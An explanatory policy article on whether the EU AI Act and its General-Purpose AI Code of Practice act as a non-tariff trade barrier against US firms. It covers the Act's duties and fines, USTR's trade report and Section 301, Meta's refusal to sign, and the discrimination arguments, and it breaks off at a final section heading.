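# The US claim that the EU's AI rules are a non-tariff trade barrier

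## What do the EU's AI rules require, and what is a non-tariff barrier?

In 2025 the Trump administration and much of the American technology industry argued that the European Union's rules on artificial intelligence unfairly burden American firms and act as a barrier to trade. They pressed the EU to drop, soften or delay the rules. The dispute concerns the AI Act, a regulation that the EU adopted in 2024, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document from July 2025 that helps companies comply with part of the Act.

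Two EU laws separate from the AI Act also come up often in this dispute. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) governs competition on large platforms, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online content. An American complaint about "EU tech rules" may be about any of the three laws.

### The AI Act's risk tiers

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It applies to any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, according to Article 2 of the amended text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A developer in San Francisco has the same duties as one in Paris if both offer the same model in the EU, whether or not they charge for it.

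Much of the Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans the most harmful uses outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The ninth prohibition, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material, took effect only in December 2026. The next tier is high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs, control the quality of their data and provide for human oversight. Lighter transparency rules require that chatbot users be told they are talking to a machine and that deepfakes be labelled. All other systems carry no obligations. The European Commission's answers to common questions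 repeat an estimate, made at the time of the original proposal, that this last group makes up 85% of AI systems.

### What providers of general-purpose models must do

A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many different tasks and which companies can build into other products. The models behind chatbots are the usual example. The Code covers only this chapter.

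*Article 53*, as the European Commission publishes it, gives every provider of a GPAI model four duties. First, the provider must keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. This documentation is not public, but the provider must give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI providers. Second, the provider must give firms that want to build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations under the Act, though the provider may protect its trade secrets.

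The other two duties concern training data. Under EU copyright law, rightsholders can reserve their works against text and data mining, and a GPAI provider must have a policy for detecting and respecting these reservations, using state-of-the-art technology where that helps. The provider must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. The AI Office issued a template for this summary in July 2025, as the law firm Clifford Chance noted in *EU AI Act* (2025).

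A provider is exempt from the first two duties if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and information on its architecture and use. It must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

That class is meant for the most capable models. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's edition, it includes any model with "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes a model has once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also add a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and it can change the threshold as the technology changes.

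According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission. *Article 55*, as published on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives them four further duties. They must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

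### The Code of Practice

These duties are broad, and the Act leaves open how a company should carry them out. For example, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* (2025), neither a developer nor a regulator could be sure what counts as enough to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. The Code is supposed to fill that gap. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, including model providers, rightsholders, academics and civil society groups, and the European Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025 (European Commission press release, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

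It has three chapters. The transparency chapter consists largely of a standard form on which a provider can record the documentation that Article 53 demands. The copyright chapter describes practical ways to meet the copyright duty. Both are open to all GPAI providers. The safety and security chapter matters only to the few companies with models that carry systemic risk, and it is much the most demanding. As the Center for AI Safety describes it, a company must write a framework for managing risk over the whole life of a model. Before a major decision such as a release, it has to identify possible systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether the result is acceptable. If it is not, the company must add safeguards before going ahead. Four risks need particular attention:

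- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation

If a new model appears riskier than those already on the EU market, the company may have to bring in outside evaluators. After a serious incident, the company must file a first report within days.

The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, promises companies that sign the Code less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance with the AI Act in other ways. But following the Code creates no legal presumption of conformity, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explained in *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Under Article 53, only harmonised European standards will create that presumption, once they exist. Until then, signatories may rely on the Code as evidence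 of compliance, and the Commission must take their commitments under the Code into account if it sets a fine. The Center for AI Safety therefore overstated the Code's legal force when it told its readers that EU regulators would assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act.

A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under the Act, but it must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission judges whether those means are adequate. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign at all, so it must do this for every duty that applies to it. Signing is voluntary, but a company has a fair reason to sign even if it dislikes parts of the text, because otherwise it must design its own proof and wait to see whether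 the Commission accepts it.

### Fines and dates

The Commission may fine a provider of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under *Article 101* in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is €3 billion. The Commission can impose a fine only if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, for example by giving misleading information or denying the Commission access to a model it wants to evaluate. The provider has a right to a hearing before the Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

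The Act's largest fines, up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, are for prohibited practices, so a model developer would face them only by engaging in one. Most other breaches, including breaches of the high-risk rules, carry the same maximum as breaches of the GPAI duties, 3% or €15 million, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* sets out. Outside the GPAI chapter, fines for small and medium-sized firms are capped at the lower of the two amounts. Article 101, which sets the GPAI fines, has no such clause, so a small European model developer is formally exposed to the full €15 million, although any fine has to be proportionate.

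| Part of the AI Act | Original start date | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million |
| GPAI duties | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 3% or €15 million |
| Transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | 3% or €15 million |
| High-risk systems | 2 August 2026 for listed uses, 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products | 3% or €15 million |

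The EU has since postponed the dates for the high-risk rules but not those for GPAI. Under the amended *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the GPAI chapter still applies from 2 August 2025, except for Article 101, which provides for fines. Providers therefore had legal duties for a year before the Commission could punish breaches, and almost all the American objections of 2025 came before or during that year. The Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, wherever the providers are headquartered. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

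### What counts as a non-tariff barrier

A tariff is a tax on imports. A non-tariff barrier is any other government measure that makes it harder or more expensive for foreign firms to sell in a market. Suppose a country requires every electric kettle to pass a safety test in one of its own laboratories. A foreign manufacturer pays no tariff, but it has to ship samples, wait for a certificate and perhaps change the design, and its kettle may already have passed a very similar test at home. The requirement is a non-tariff barrier in this broad sense, even though it may also prevent fires.

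The American government's own definition is nearly as broad. In its 2024 report on trade barriers, the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which conducts US trade policy, conceded that trade barriers "elude fixed definitions" and described them as measures that "unduly impede" international exchange (Thompson Hine SmarTrade, *USTR Releases 2024 National Trade Estimate Report on Foreign Trade Barriers*, 2024). Whether a measure counts as a barrier therefore depends largely on how "unduly" is interpreted. In an earlier edition, USTR listed measures that protect domestic firms from foreign competition as one of several kinds of barrier (summarised by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg in *Trade Barriers to E-Commerce, Farm Goods Highlighted in Annual Report*). Others were measures that hamper American electronic commerce or stop data from crossing borders, so a rule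 can meet the definition without favouring local firms.

Calling the AI Act a non-tariff barrier does not explain what is wrong with it. Critics tend to treat three different charges as one, but each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that the rules take a lot of money and time to comply with. Compliance bills and delayed launches show how much the kettle test takes, but local manufacturers may spend just as much. Another claim is that the rules are unwise, because the test catches few dangerous kettles or keeps good ones off the shelves. A European firm can make this policy argument as readily as an American one.

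Discrimination is a separate question because it requires comparing how a rule treats foreign and domestic firms. A law that requires a safety test for kettles but exempts local ones plainly discriminates. De facto discrimination, in which a law applies the same wording to all firms but affects them unequally, is harder to judge. Suppose only kettles above two litres need the test, and the country's own factories make nothing larger than one litre. Foreign firms then bear the whole burden. Whether this is unfair depends a good deal on whether large kettles are more dangerous. If they are, the unequal burden may just reflect who makes the dangerous product. The AI Act's general rule on scope covers providers inside and outside the EU alike, so a charge of discrimination against it has to rest mainly on its effects or on how the Commission enforces it.

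### The NTE report and Section 301

The US government uses two instruments to turn complaints like these into trade policy. The first is the National Trade Estimate (NTE) report, which lists foreign measures that USTR regards as significant trade barriers. USTR must submit it to the President and Congress by 31 March each year. USTR (2026) says it prepares the report with other agencies and US embassies and asks the public for comments, so companies and trade associations can propose entries.

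A listing in USTR's National Trade Estimate report has no legal effect of its own. It imposes no tariff, opens no investigation and places no obligation on the EU. It is also not a finding that the measure is illegitimate, though Americans have disagreed about whether legitimate rules belong in the report at all. USTR trimmed the 2024 edition, and WTTL's *USTR National Trade Estimate Report Released* quoted a defence of the change, which held that every government has a sovereign right to regulate for legitimate reasons and that the report had grown to include measures without regard to that right. Bill Reinsch of the think tank CSIS replied that this missed the point of the statute. He cared about "how they affect us", however valid the measures might be for the country that adopted them. On that reading, an entry in the report is evidence of cost to American exporters but little evidence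 of discrimination.

The report can still matter politically. The 2025 edition came out two days before an expected announcement of sweeping new tariffs, which officials had said would be based partly on the extent of foreign barriers, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted in *USTR Enumerates Foreign Trade Barriers Ahead of Tariff Announcement*.

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 has legal force. Under the process described in the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026), any interested party can petition the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which has 45 days to decide whether to investigate. USTR can also start an investigation itself. In either case, it must publish a notice, take comments, offer a hearing and ask the foreign government for consultations. If no trade agreement is at issue, it has 12 months to reach a decision.

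If USTR finds that a foreign practice breaches a trade agreement, or is "unjustifiable" and burdens American commerce, it must act. If it finds the practice "unreasonable or discriminatory" and a burden on commerce, it may act. Commerce here includes services and investment, so a rule on AI models could qualify. USTR can impose tariffs or other import restrictions, withdraw trade concessions, or enter a binding agreement in which the other government drops the practice or provides compensation. Tariffs take priority over other import restrictions, so a dispute over digital rules can end in duties on ordinary goods. In a similar case, USTR opened an investigation in July 2025 into Brazil's practices on digital trade and electronic payments, among other things, and in July 2026 the United States imposed a 25% tariff with exemptions for certain goods.

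Under Section 301, a practice can be actionable if it is "unreasonable or discriminatory"; it need not be both. In November 2026 USTR (2026) found that 14 economies' practices on manufacturing overcapacity were "unreasonable" and burdened US commerce, which was enough to make them actionable. The United States could therefore in principle use Section 301 against the AI Act without showing that the Act treats American firms worse than European ones.

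Most of the recent pressure for a Section 301 case against the EU has targeted laws other than the AI Act. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) explored an investigation into the DMA. In July 2026 a group of US lawmakers asked for one into the DMA and the DSA, according to Stanciuc's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (2026). Two days later the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, protested against a fine of nearly $1 billion on Google and two decisions under the DMA. His statement, USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), did not mention the AI Act. President Trump then announced an investigation over fines on American technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). In a paper updated on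 2 November 2026, the Congressional Research Service lists six Section 301 investigations since 2025, none of them about the AI Act, the DMA or the DSA.

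## What did US officials and companies object to, and why did Meta refuse to sign?

In early 2025 most American complaints about EU technology rules concerned laws other than the AI Act. In January President Trump told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the EU's tech regulations were "a form of taxation", according to Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*. When the Commission fined Apple and Meta a combined €700 million under the DMA in April, a White House spokesman called it "economic extortion". The AI Act and the Code became part of this dispute gradually, and partly in private.

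### Vance's speech in Paris

Vice President JD Vance made the best-known version of the complaint on 11 February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He wanted international rules that foster AI rather than strangle it, and he asked Europeans in particular to view the technology with optimism.

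He then said the administration was troubled by reports that foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws on US tech companies", which America "cannot and will not accept". He gave two EU laws as examples. He criticised the DSA for its rules on taking down content and policing misinformation, and said the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, imposes endless compliance costs on smaller firms and has led some to block European users.

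Vance did not name the AI Act or the Code, and he did not call any European rule a trade barrier. The Associated Press (2025) reported the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks, which is a fair reading because the AI Act was the obvious European example of the regulation he was warning against. But he objected to AI rules as unwise, and his remarks about American companies were about other laws.

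Vance also argued that the loudest demands for safety regulation often come from companies that already dominate the market, and that such rules may serve those companies rather than the public. This is hard to reconcile with the later trade complaint that the rules single out America's largest developers for harm, since most of the dominant AI companies in early 2025 were American.

### From complaint to trade policy

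Ten days later, on 21 February, Trump signed a memorandum on defending American companies from "overseas extortion", with tariffs as a possible response. He objected to digital services taxes, which fall on the revenue of large online companies, and to foreign rules on digital services that in his view burden American companies more than domestic ones. This was an open charge of discrimination, but it concerned digital services. The law firm Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* describes the memorandum as an instruction to USTR to scrutinise the DMA, the DSA and European digital taxes.

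The AI Act is not on that list. Trump also asked officials to look at foreign regulations that could inhibit the growth of American companies, a description broad enough to cover the AI Act, though he did not name it. In March 2026, the US ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, called for new talks on non-tariff barriers, and even then Steptoe took the phrase to mean the DMA and the DSA.

The NTE report that USTR published on 31 March 2025 named the AI Act. *Trump's USTR Puts America First* (2025), by the technology trade association NetChoice, welcomes the entry and argues that the Act's rules "disproportionately hit" American firms at the front of AI development. Its summary of the changes since 2024 is more restrained, crediting USTR with highlighting how the DMA targets American companies but describing the AI Act only as a new compliance burden.

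The Trump administration revived an older objection. NetChoice presented the entry as new, but it was new only compared with the 2024 edition. In 2024, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) had complained that USTR was playing down many barriers it used to cite, and gave the AI Act as an example of a measure USTR had identified in earlier years.

Critics of the administration agree that USTR lists the AI Act but draw the opposite conclusion from the listing. *2025 Annual USTR Report Resurrects Corporate Wishlist* (2025), from the consumer group Public Citizen, counted AI laws among the legitimate public policies under attack. A year later the group's trade director, St. Louis (2026), reported in *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* that the AI Act was listed again. This time USTR also listed AI policies in five other jurisdictions, including Japan's subsidies for domestic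 AI and procurement rules in Korea and Ecuador. According to St. Louis, USTR objected to those five mainly because they build up local AI industries. The AI Act gives European developers no subsidy and no preference in public contracts, so being listed beside Japan's subsidies does not make it protectionist. USTR did not mention the AI Act when it announced the 2026 report.

Industry had asked for entries of this kind. In October 2025 the Consumer Technology Association urged USTR to address foreign digital measures, including some on AI. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre rather than a trade association, made a similar case in its own submission. It named the AI Act, the DMA and the GDPR as significant barriers to American exports and investment, and estimated that each costs major American technology firms more than $100 million a year in direct compliance.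 CCIA (2026) filed its list for the next edition on 28 October.

Public Citizen's *Trump Administration Doing Big Tech's Bidding in Targeting Digital Regulations Worldwide* (2026) compares such submissions with the 2026 report and traces the government's agenda directly to the industry's demands. Some overlap is expected, because USTR invites companies to propose entries. The overlap shows where the complaints came from, but not whether they are justified.

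### The letter of April 2025

The US government's most direct intervention on the AI rules was private. On 25 April 2025, *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) revealed that the US Mission to the EU, Washington's embassy in Brussels, had written to the European Commission and several European governments. The Mission urged them not to adopt the Code as it then stood, in its third draft. Writing to governments as well as the Commission made sense because representatives of the member states were due to give an opinion on the Code before its adoption.

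Three news organisations reported parts of the letter, and together they give a reasonable picture of the objections:

- The Code was excessively burdensome, according to a person who described the letter to Volpicelli and colleagues at Bloomberg. The Mission also raised concerns about the AI Act as a whole, and offered to make American technology experts available to EU officials.
- The Code went beyond the law. "Several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act," the Mission wrote, in a passage that Politico published in Haeck (2025), in *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*.
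- The Code needed changes "to better enable AI innovation", a phrase that Haeck read as a nod to the Commission's own new emphasis on innovation.
- The EU should pause the implementation of the AI Act, or at least repair the flaws in the Code, as MLex's *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice for AI models* reported.

The Mission left open the possibility of a revised Code, so Bloomberg's headline that Washington was pressing Europe to "ditch" the rulebook was a little too strong. The reported objections concern cost, legal scope and the effect on innovation. None is that the Code treats American firms worse than European ones, and Mistral, the leading French developer, could have raised all of them.

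The US government had also lobbied over the AI Act under President Biden. In an unofficial paper of October 2022, it proposed detailed changes to the draft. It asked for clearer wording to show that a system on the list of high-risk uses could still avoid being classed as high-risk. It also wanted one of the prohibitions loosened so that the Act would not hamper cooperation with European authorities on safety at major public events. By 2025 the US government had gone from requesting changes to the draft to asking for a pause.

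The claim that the Code exceeded the Act came largely from industry. Meta and Google had both made it, and in February a Google executive had said that the draft's provisions on copyright and third-party testing went too far. After the Commission missed its 2 May deadline for the Code, Boniface de Champris of CCIA told Haeck that the delay came from months lost to debates outside the Act's agreed scope, including one on a proposal that EU legislators had explicitly rejected.

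That some of the Code's elements are "not found" in the Act is a weak criticism, because the Code exists to fill in what the Act leaves open. The objection is stronger where the Code adds a duty. Article 55, for instance, requires adversarial testing but does not require outsiders to do any of it, and the Act's preamble mentions independent external testing only as one option. The Code calls for outside evaluators in some cases, which follows the stricter of two readings of the Act. A company can reasonably object to that, even if the stricter reading is better for safety.

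European critics made the opposite complaint, that the Code was too favourable to AI companies. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, said the Code should not be designed "primarily to make AI model providers happy". He and other lawmakers had opposed a decision in March to remove large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that companies must manage. Two non-profit groups complained that large technology companies had structural advantages in the drafting. CCIA answered that model providers made up only 5% of the roughly 1,000 participants, although that share is weak evidence of who had the most influence.

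### Meta's refusal

In February 2025, long before the Code was final, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, told an event in Brussels that the draft was "unworkable and infeasible" and that Meta would not sign it as it stood. Volpicelli and colleagues also quoted him as saying that the United States now had an administration prepared to defend American technology companies, and that Meta would "make sure that they understand what we experience". This was close to an open appeal for help. The Mission's letter followed about two months later and repeated points that Meta and others had made, but several companies were lobbying at the time, and nothing on the public record ties the letter to Meta in particular.

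On 18 July, eight days after the final Code came out, Kaplan announced on LinkedIn that Meta would not sign, and wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and contained measures that went far beyond the scope of the AI Act, but he did not specify the uncertainties or the measures.

Kaplan argued that the rules would hurt Europeans as well as Americans, and did not allege discrimination against American firms. He warned that the rules would hold back European businesses that wanted to build on advanced models, and he pointed to a letter in which more than 40 large European companies, including Airbus, had asked the EU to delay the AI Act.

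The uncertainty he complained of is real, since even companies that sign the Code are not legally presumed to comply with the law, but refusing to sign only adds to it. His other objection, that the Code demands more than the law, better explains Meta's decision. A company that thinks so has a reason not to commit to the extra requirements, particularly when the Commission will judge it against its commitments.

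All three chapters were relevant to Meta. The company reported training its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, with about 3.8 × 10^25 computing operations, nearly four times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, but the open-source exemption does not apply above that threshold.

### Who signed, and why

Most of Meta's American competitors signed. TechTarget's *U.S. could feel effects of EU AI Act as companies comply* names OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Anthropic among the signatories, along with Mistral and Canada's Cohere. The Commission's August 2025 list also included IBM, the German developer Aleph Alpha and several small European firms, but no major Chinese developer.

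| Developer | Home country | Position on the Code, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM | United States | Signed in full |
| xAI | United States | Signed only the safety and security chapter |
| Meta | United States | Refused |
| Mistral | France | Signed in full |
| Aleph Alpha | Germany | Signed in full |
| Cohere | Canada | Signed in full |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | China | Did not sign |

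The companies gave different reasons for signing. Anthropic argued that the Code reflected principles of transparency and safety that it already supported, and it had already published its own framework for managing severe risks. OpenAI described signing as part of its commitment to offering secure models in Europe. Google was more reluctant. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, wrote on 30 July that the company would sign, hoping to give Europeans access to first-rate AI tools, but still feared that the AI Act and the Code would slow AI development in Europe. He singled out departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that might expose trade secrets.

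xAI split the Code along similar lines. It said that it supported AI safety and would sign the chapter on that subject, but it called other parts of the rules "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach. It thus accepted the heaviest commitments in the Code and rejected the lighter ones. Mistral, for its part, had joined the European companies that asked for a delay to the AI Act, and then signed the Code anyway. Signing evidently did not mean approval.

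Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said on 30 July that leading American companies were being forced to sign the Code to gain access to the EU's large market (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'*). He was wrong about the law, since the Code is voluntary, but partly right about the incentives, because the Commission had made signing the easier option. The companies had also shown some interest of their own. In May, an official in the AI Office told Euronews that American firms did not seem to have changed their attitude to the Code since Trump took office (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*).

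### What follows for a company that stays out

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had already told Haeck in May 2025 that signatories would benefit from "increased trust" from the AI Office. Benifei wanted to go further and make the obligations behind the Code "somehow applicable" to companies that did not sign. Under the Commission's guidelines for model providers, published the same day Meta refused, a company that does not sign has to explain to the AI Office how it complies, for example by comparing its own measures with those in the Code. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it works.

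Refusing to sign did not make the Code irrelevant to Meta. If Meta follows the Commission's suggestion, it will compare its own measures with the Code's, although it can still argue that a particular measure is unnecessary. The Commission offered signatories some leniency in return for their commitments, saying that during the first year it would not treat those acting in good faith as having broken their commitments merely because they had not yet carried out all of them.

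A company that refused to sign risked little until August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. Refusing is still not a breach in itself, but the Commission can now inspect Meta's models and fine the company if it fails to meet its duties under the Act. Meta's older Llama models have a grace period until August 2027, but this doesn't cover any model the company has placed on the EU market since August 2025.

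Apart from the summary of training data, most of what a provider must document is not public, so outsiders can see little of how Meta meets these duties.

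## Do the rules discriminate against American firms?

The AI Act's wording treats all firms alike, so a charge of discrimination has to rest on its effects. Two research organisations have made that case in detail. The more recent version is *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath 2026), a commentary for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) made the case earlier, in the list of trade barriers it sent to USTR for the agency's 2026 report. Both organisations have taken money from technology companies, including Google, so their figures are worth checking.

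### The case that they do

American companies supply most of the AI that Europeans use, and Nagrath concludes that they will bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs. According to figures Nagrath cites, American developers produced 40 foundation models while European developers produced three, and American chatbots receive more than 95% of chatbot traffic in Europe. Twelve developers have probably trained a model above the 10^25 threshold, which brings the heaviest duties. Seven of them are American and only one is European.

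Nagrath makes the same claim about high-risk systems, but with weaker evidence. Nagrath cites Palantir, whose software police forces use in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands, and a market report in which 13 of 20 leading health-care AI companies have American headquarters. Neither shows who makes the recruitment, credit-scoring and exam software that the high-risk rules also cover.

ICLE puts more weight on fixed costs. The provider of a high-risk system has to set up risk management, data controls and documentation before its first sale in the EU, however little it expects to sell. ICLE cites a CCIA estimate that the Act will cost each large provider of online services $15.2 million a year on average, and another estimate of up to €400,000 per high-risk system for a small firm. A start-up in Texas that hopes to earn €200,000 a year from European customers might reasonably stay away. ICLE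 also expects the high-risk rules to cover far more systems than the Commission first projected. The Commission put the share at 5–15%, while surveys of developers suggest 33–50%.

Vague duties add to the cost. The data behind a high-risk system must be, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete", and a company can only guess how much cleaning is enough. ICLE argues that such uncertainty makes companies delay or abandon investments that would otherwise be profitable. Vagueness also gives officials discretion, which they could use to treat foreign companies more harshly. ICLE makes that accusation about the GDPR, under which Meta received a record €1.2 billion fine, but has no comparable example under the AI Act. The Commission has been able to fine model providers only since August 2026, so there is hardly any enforcement to judge.

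ICLE estimates the total damage to American exports at more than $500 million a year. Most of that comes from multiplying the CCIA estimate by at least 30 companies. The rest includes revenue lost when Apple, Google and Meta launched AI products late in Europe, but ICLE seems to attribute the effects of other laws to the AI Act. Apple blamed the DMA when it held back Apple Intelligence in 2024, and Meta postponed its AI assistant that year after the Irish privacy regulator objected to its use of personal data.

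The fixed costs are real, but they are poor evidence of discrimination. A start-up in Lyon faces the same costs as the start-up in Texas and, unlike the Texan one, cannot avoid them by selling only at home. ICLE argues that fixed costs protect established European firms from American challengers. But in general-purpose AI the established firms are mostly American, so any protection probably goes to them. ICLE itself points out that large incumbents can spread such costs over more revenue, and for a company of Microsoft's size, $15.2 million is about 0.005% of annual revenue.

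### How large a fine could be

Both organisations also object that the Act bases fines on worldwide turnover. Nagrath uses the example of Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year. Its AI business brought in about $13 billion a year, less than 5% of the total. The maximum fine for breaching the GPAI rules is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Microsoft, 3% would be about $8.5 billion, or roughly 65% of a year's AI revenue.

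For a model developer with an annual turnover of €50 million, 3% would be only €1.5 million, so the €15 million maximum fine applies instead. That is 30% of the company's turnover. Any developer with a turnover below €500 million, the point at which 3% equals €15 million, faces a maximum fine above 3% of its turnover.

| | Microsoft | Developer with €50 million turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of turnover | $8.5 billion | €1.5 million |
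| Maximum fine under the GPAI rules | $8.5 billion | €15 million |
| Maximum as a share of turnover | 3% | 30% |
| Maximum as a share of AI revenue | about 65% | 30%, if it sells only AI |

The Act's lower caps on fines for small and medium-sized firms do not apply to fines under the general-purpose AI (GPAI) rules. The same developer could be fined at most €1.5 million for breaching the high-risk rules if it has fewer than 250 staff.

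Relative to turnover, the small firm's exposure is ten times Microsoft's. Nagrath instead compares the fine with AI revenue, and Microsoft does worse on that measure because it sells so much besides AI. An American company of the same size that sold only AI would risk 3% of its AI revenue, while a diversified European group such as Siemens would risk more, as Microsoft does. The $13 billion figure for Microsoft's AI business is from January 2025, and the business has almost certainly grown since, but the figure also includes computing infrastructure, which the AI Act does not regulate.

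ICLE argues that global American firms face far larger penalties than "EU firms of comparable size" that sell mainly in Europe. If size means turnover, this is wrong, because two companies that each earn €100 billion face the same €3 billion maximum wherever they earn it. The American company does risk more relative to its European sales, which is a fair objection to the formula. If a quarter of its turnover comes from the EU, €3 billion is 12% of its European revenue, compared with 3% for a company that sells only in the EU. Basing the maximum on EU turnover would remove this difference, but the Commission could then threaten only a small fine against a company that had a dangerous model and few European customers.

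Nagrath and ICLE both emphasize the Act's 7% maximum fine, but a company that sells a chatbot or a coding tool can avoid that maximum by not engaging in prohibited practices such as social scoring.

### Burden and market share

American firms bear a larger burden in large part because they have a larger share of the market. Nagrath's own explanation for why Chinese firms "face no comparable burden" is that they have a smaller footprint in Europe. Their chatbots have 0.03% of European traffic. In Germany, 2% of companies that use AI rely on DeepSeek, and more than 76% rely on American models. Nothing in the Act would exempt DeepSeek from the same rules if it became popular.

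The comparison is also hard to reconcile with ICLE's argument. If the main costs are fixed, a company with few EU sales pays as much as one with many, and more per sale. DeepSeek has to document a model it offers in the EU whether it has a thousand users there or ten million. The open-source exemption helps some Chinese companies, but American developers can use it on the same terms.

Mistral, almost certainly the only European developer above the threshold, has the same duties as OpenAI. In December 2025, USTR warned that it could impose fees or restrictions on foreign services and named Mistral among the European companies that had enjoyed open access to the American market, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. The warning was about European digital taxes and rules on digital commerce, not the AI Act, but similar retaliation over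 the Act could fall on a company that already has to comply with it. Mistral and other large European firms had also asked for the Act to be delayed, which would be odd if it protected them.

The Americans can answer that a threshold may still favour local firms if those firms seldom reach it. There is some reason for this suspicion, since in late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models, and Mistral lobbied for lighter treatment. The final text set the threshold above anything Mistral was then known to have released. However, this spared Mistral the extra duties only briefly, and the duties apply to any company that crosses the threshold, whatever its nationality.

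The threshold also has a safety purpose. Models trained with more computing power are usually more capable, and some of the risks in the Code, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, grow with capability. Computing power is a rough measure because developers keep getting more out of the same amount, but the Commission can add a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. American companies make up 58% of the developers probably above the threshold, well below their 95% share of chatbot traffic. The comparison is loose because a count of developers gives a small one the same weight as OpenAI, but it gives little reason to think the category was designed to target American firms.

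In its *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report*, Public Citizen asked USTR to drop the AI Act from the 2026 edition, along with privacy, competition and online safety laws. It argued that the report should cover actual trade policies, such as tariffs, quotas and import licences, and should not label public-interest laws as barriers, especially when they treat domestic and foreign firms alike. It also warned that the label would give companies an argument against similar laws in the United States, and that American attacks on digital rules were encouraging other countries to look for alternatives to American suppliers.

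The warning about domestic laws is sound, because a US state's AI rules could be described in the same terms. But Public Citizen's proposal to confine the report to tariffs, quotas and licences is too narrow, because a safety test can serve the public and still put foreign firms at an unfair disadvantage. Public Citizen argues about what belongs in the report but did not examine which firms bear the AI Act's costs, so its comments do little to answer Nagrath's figures.

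### The trade-law test

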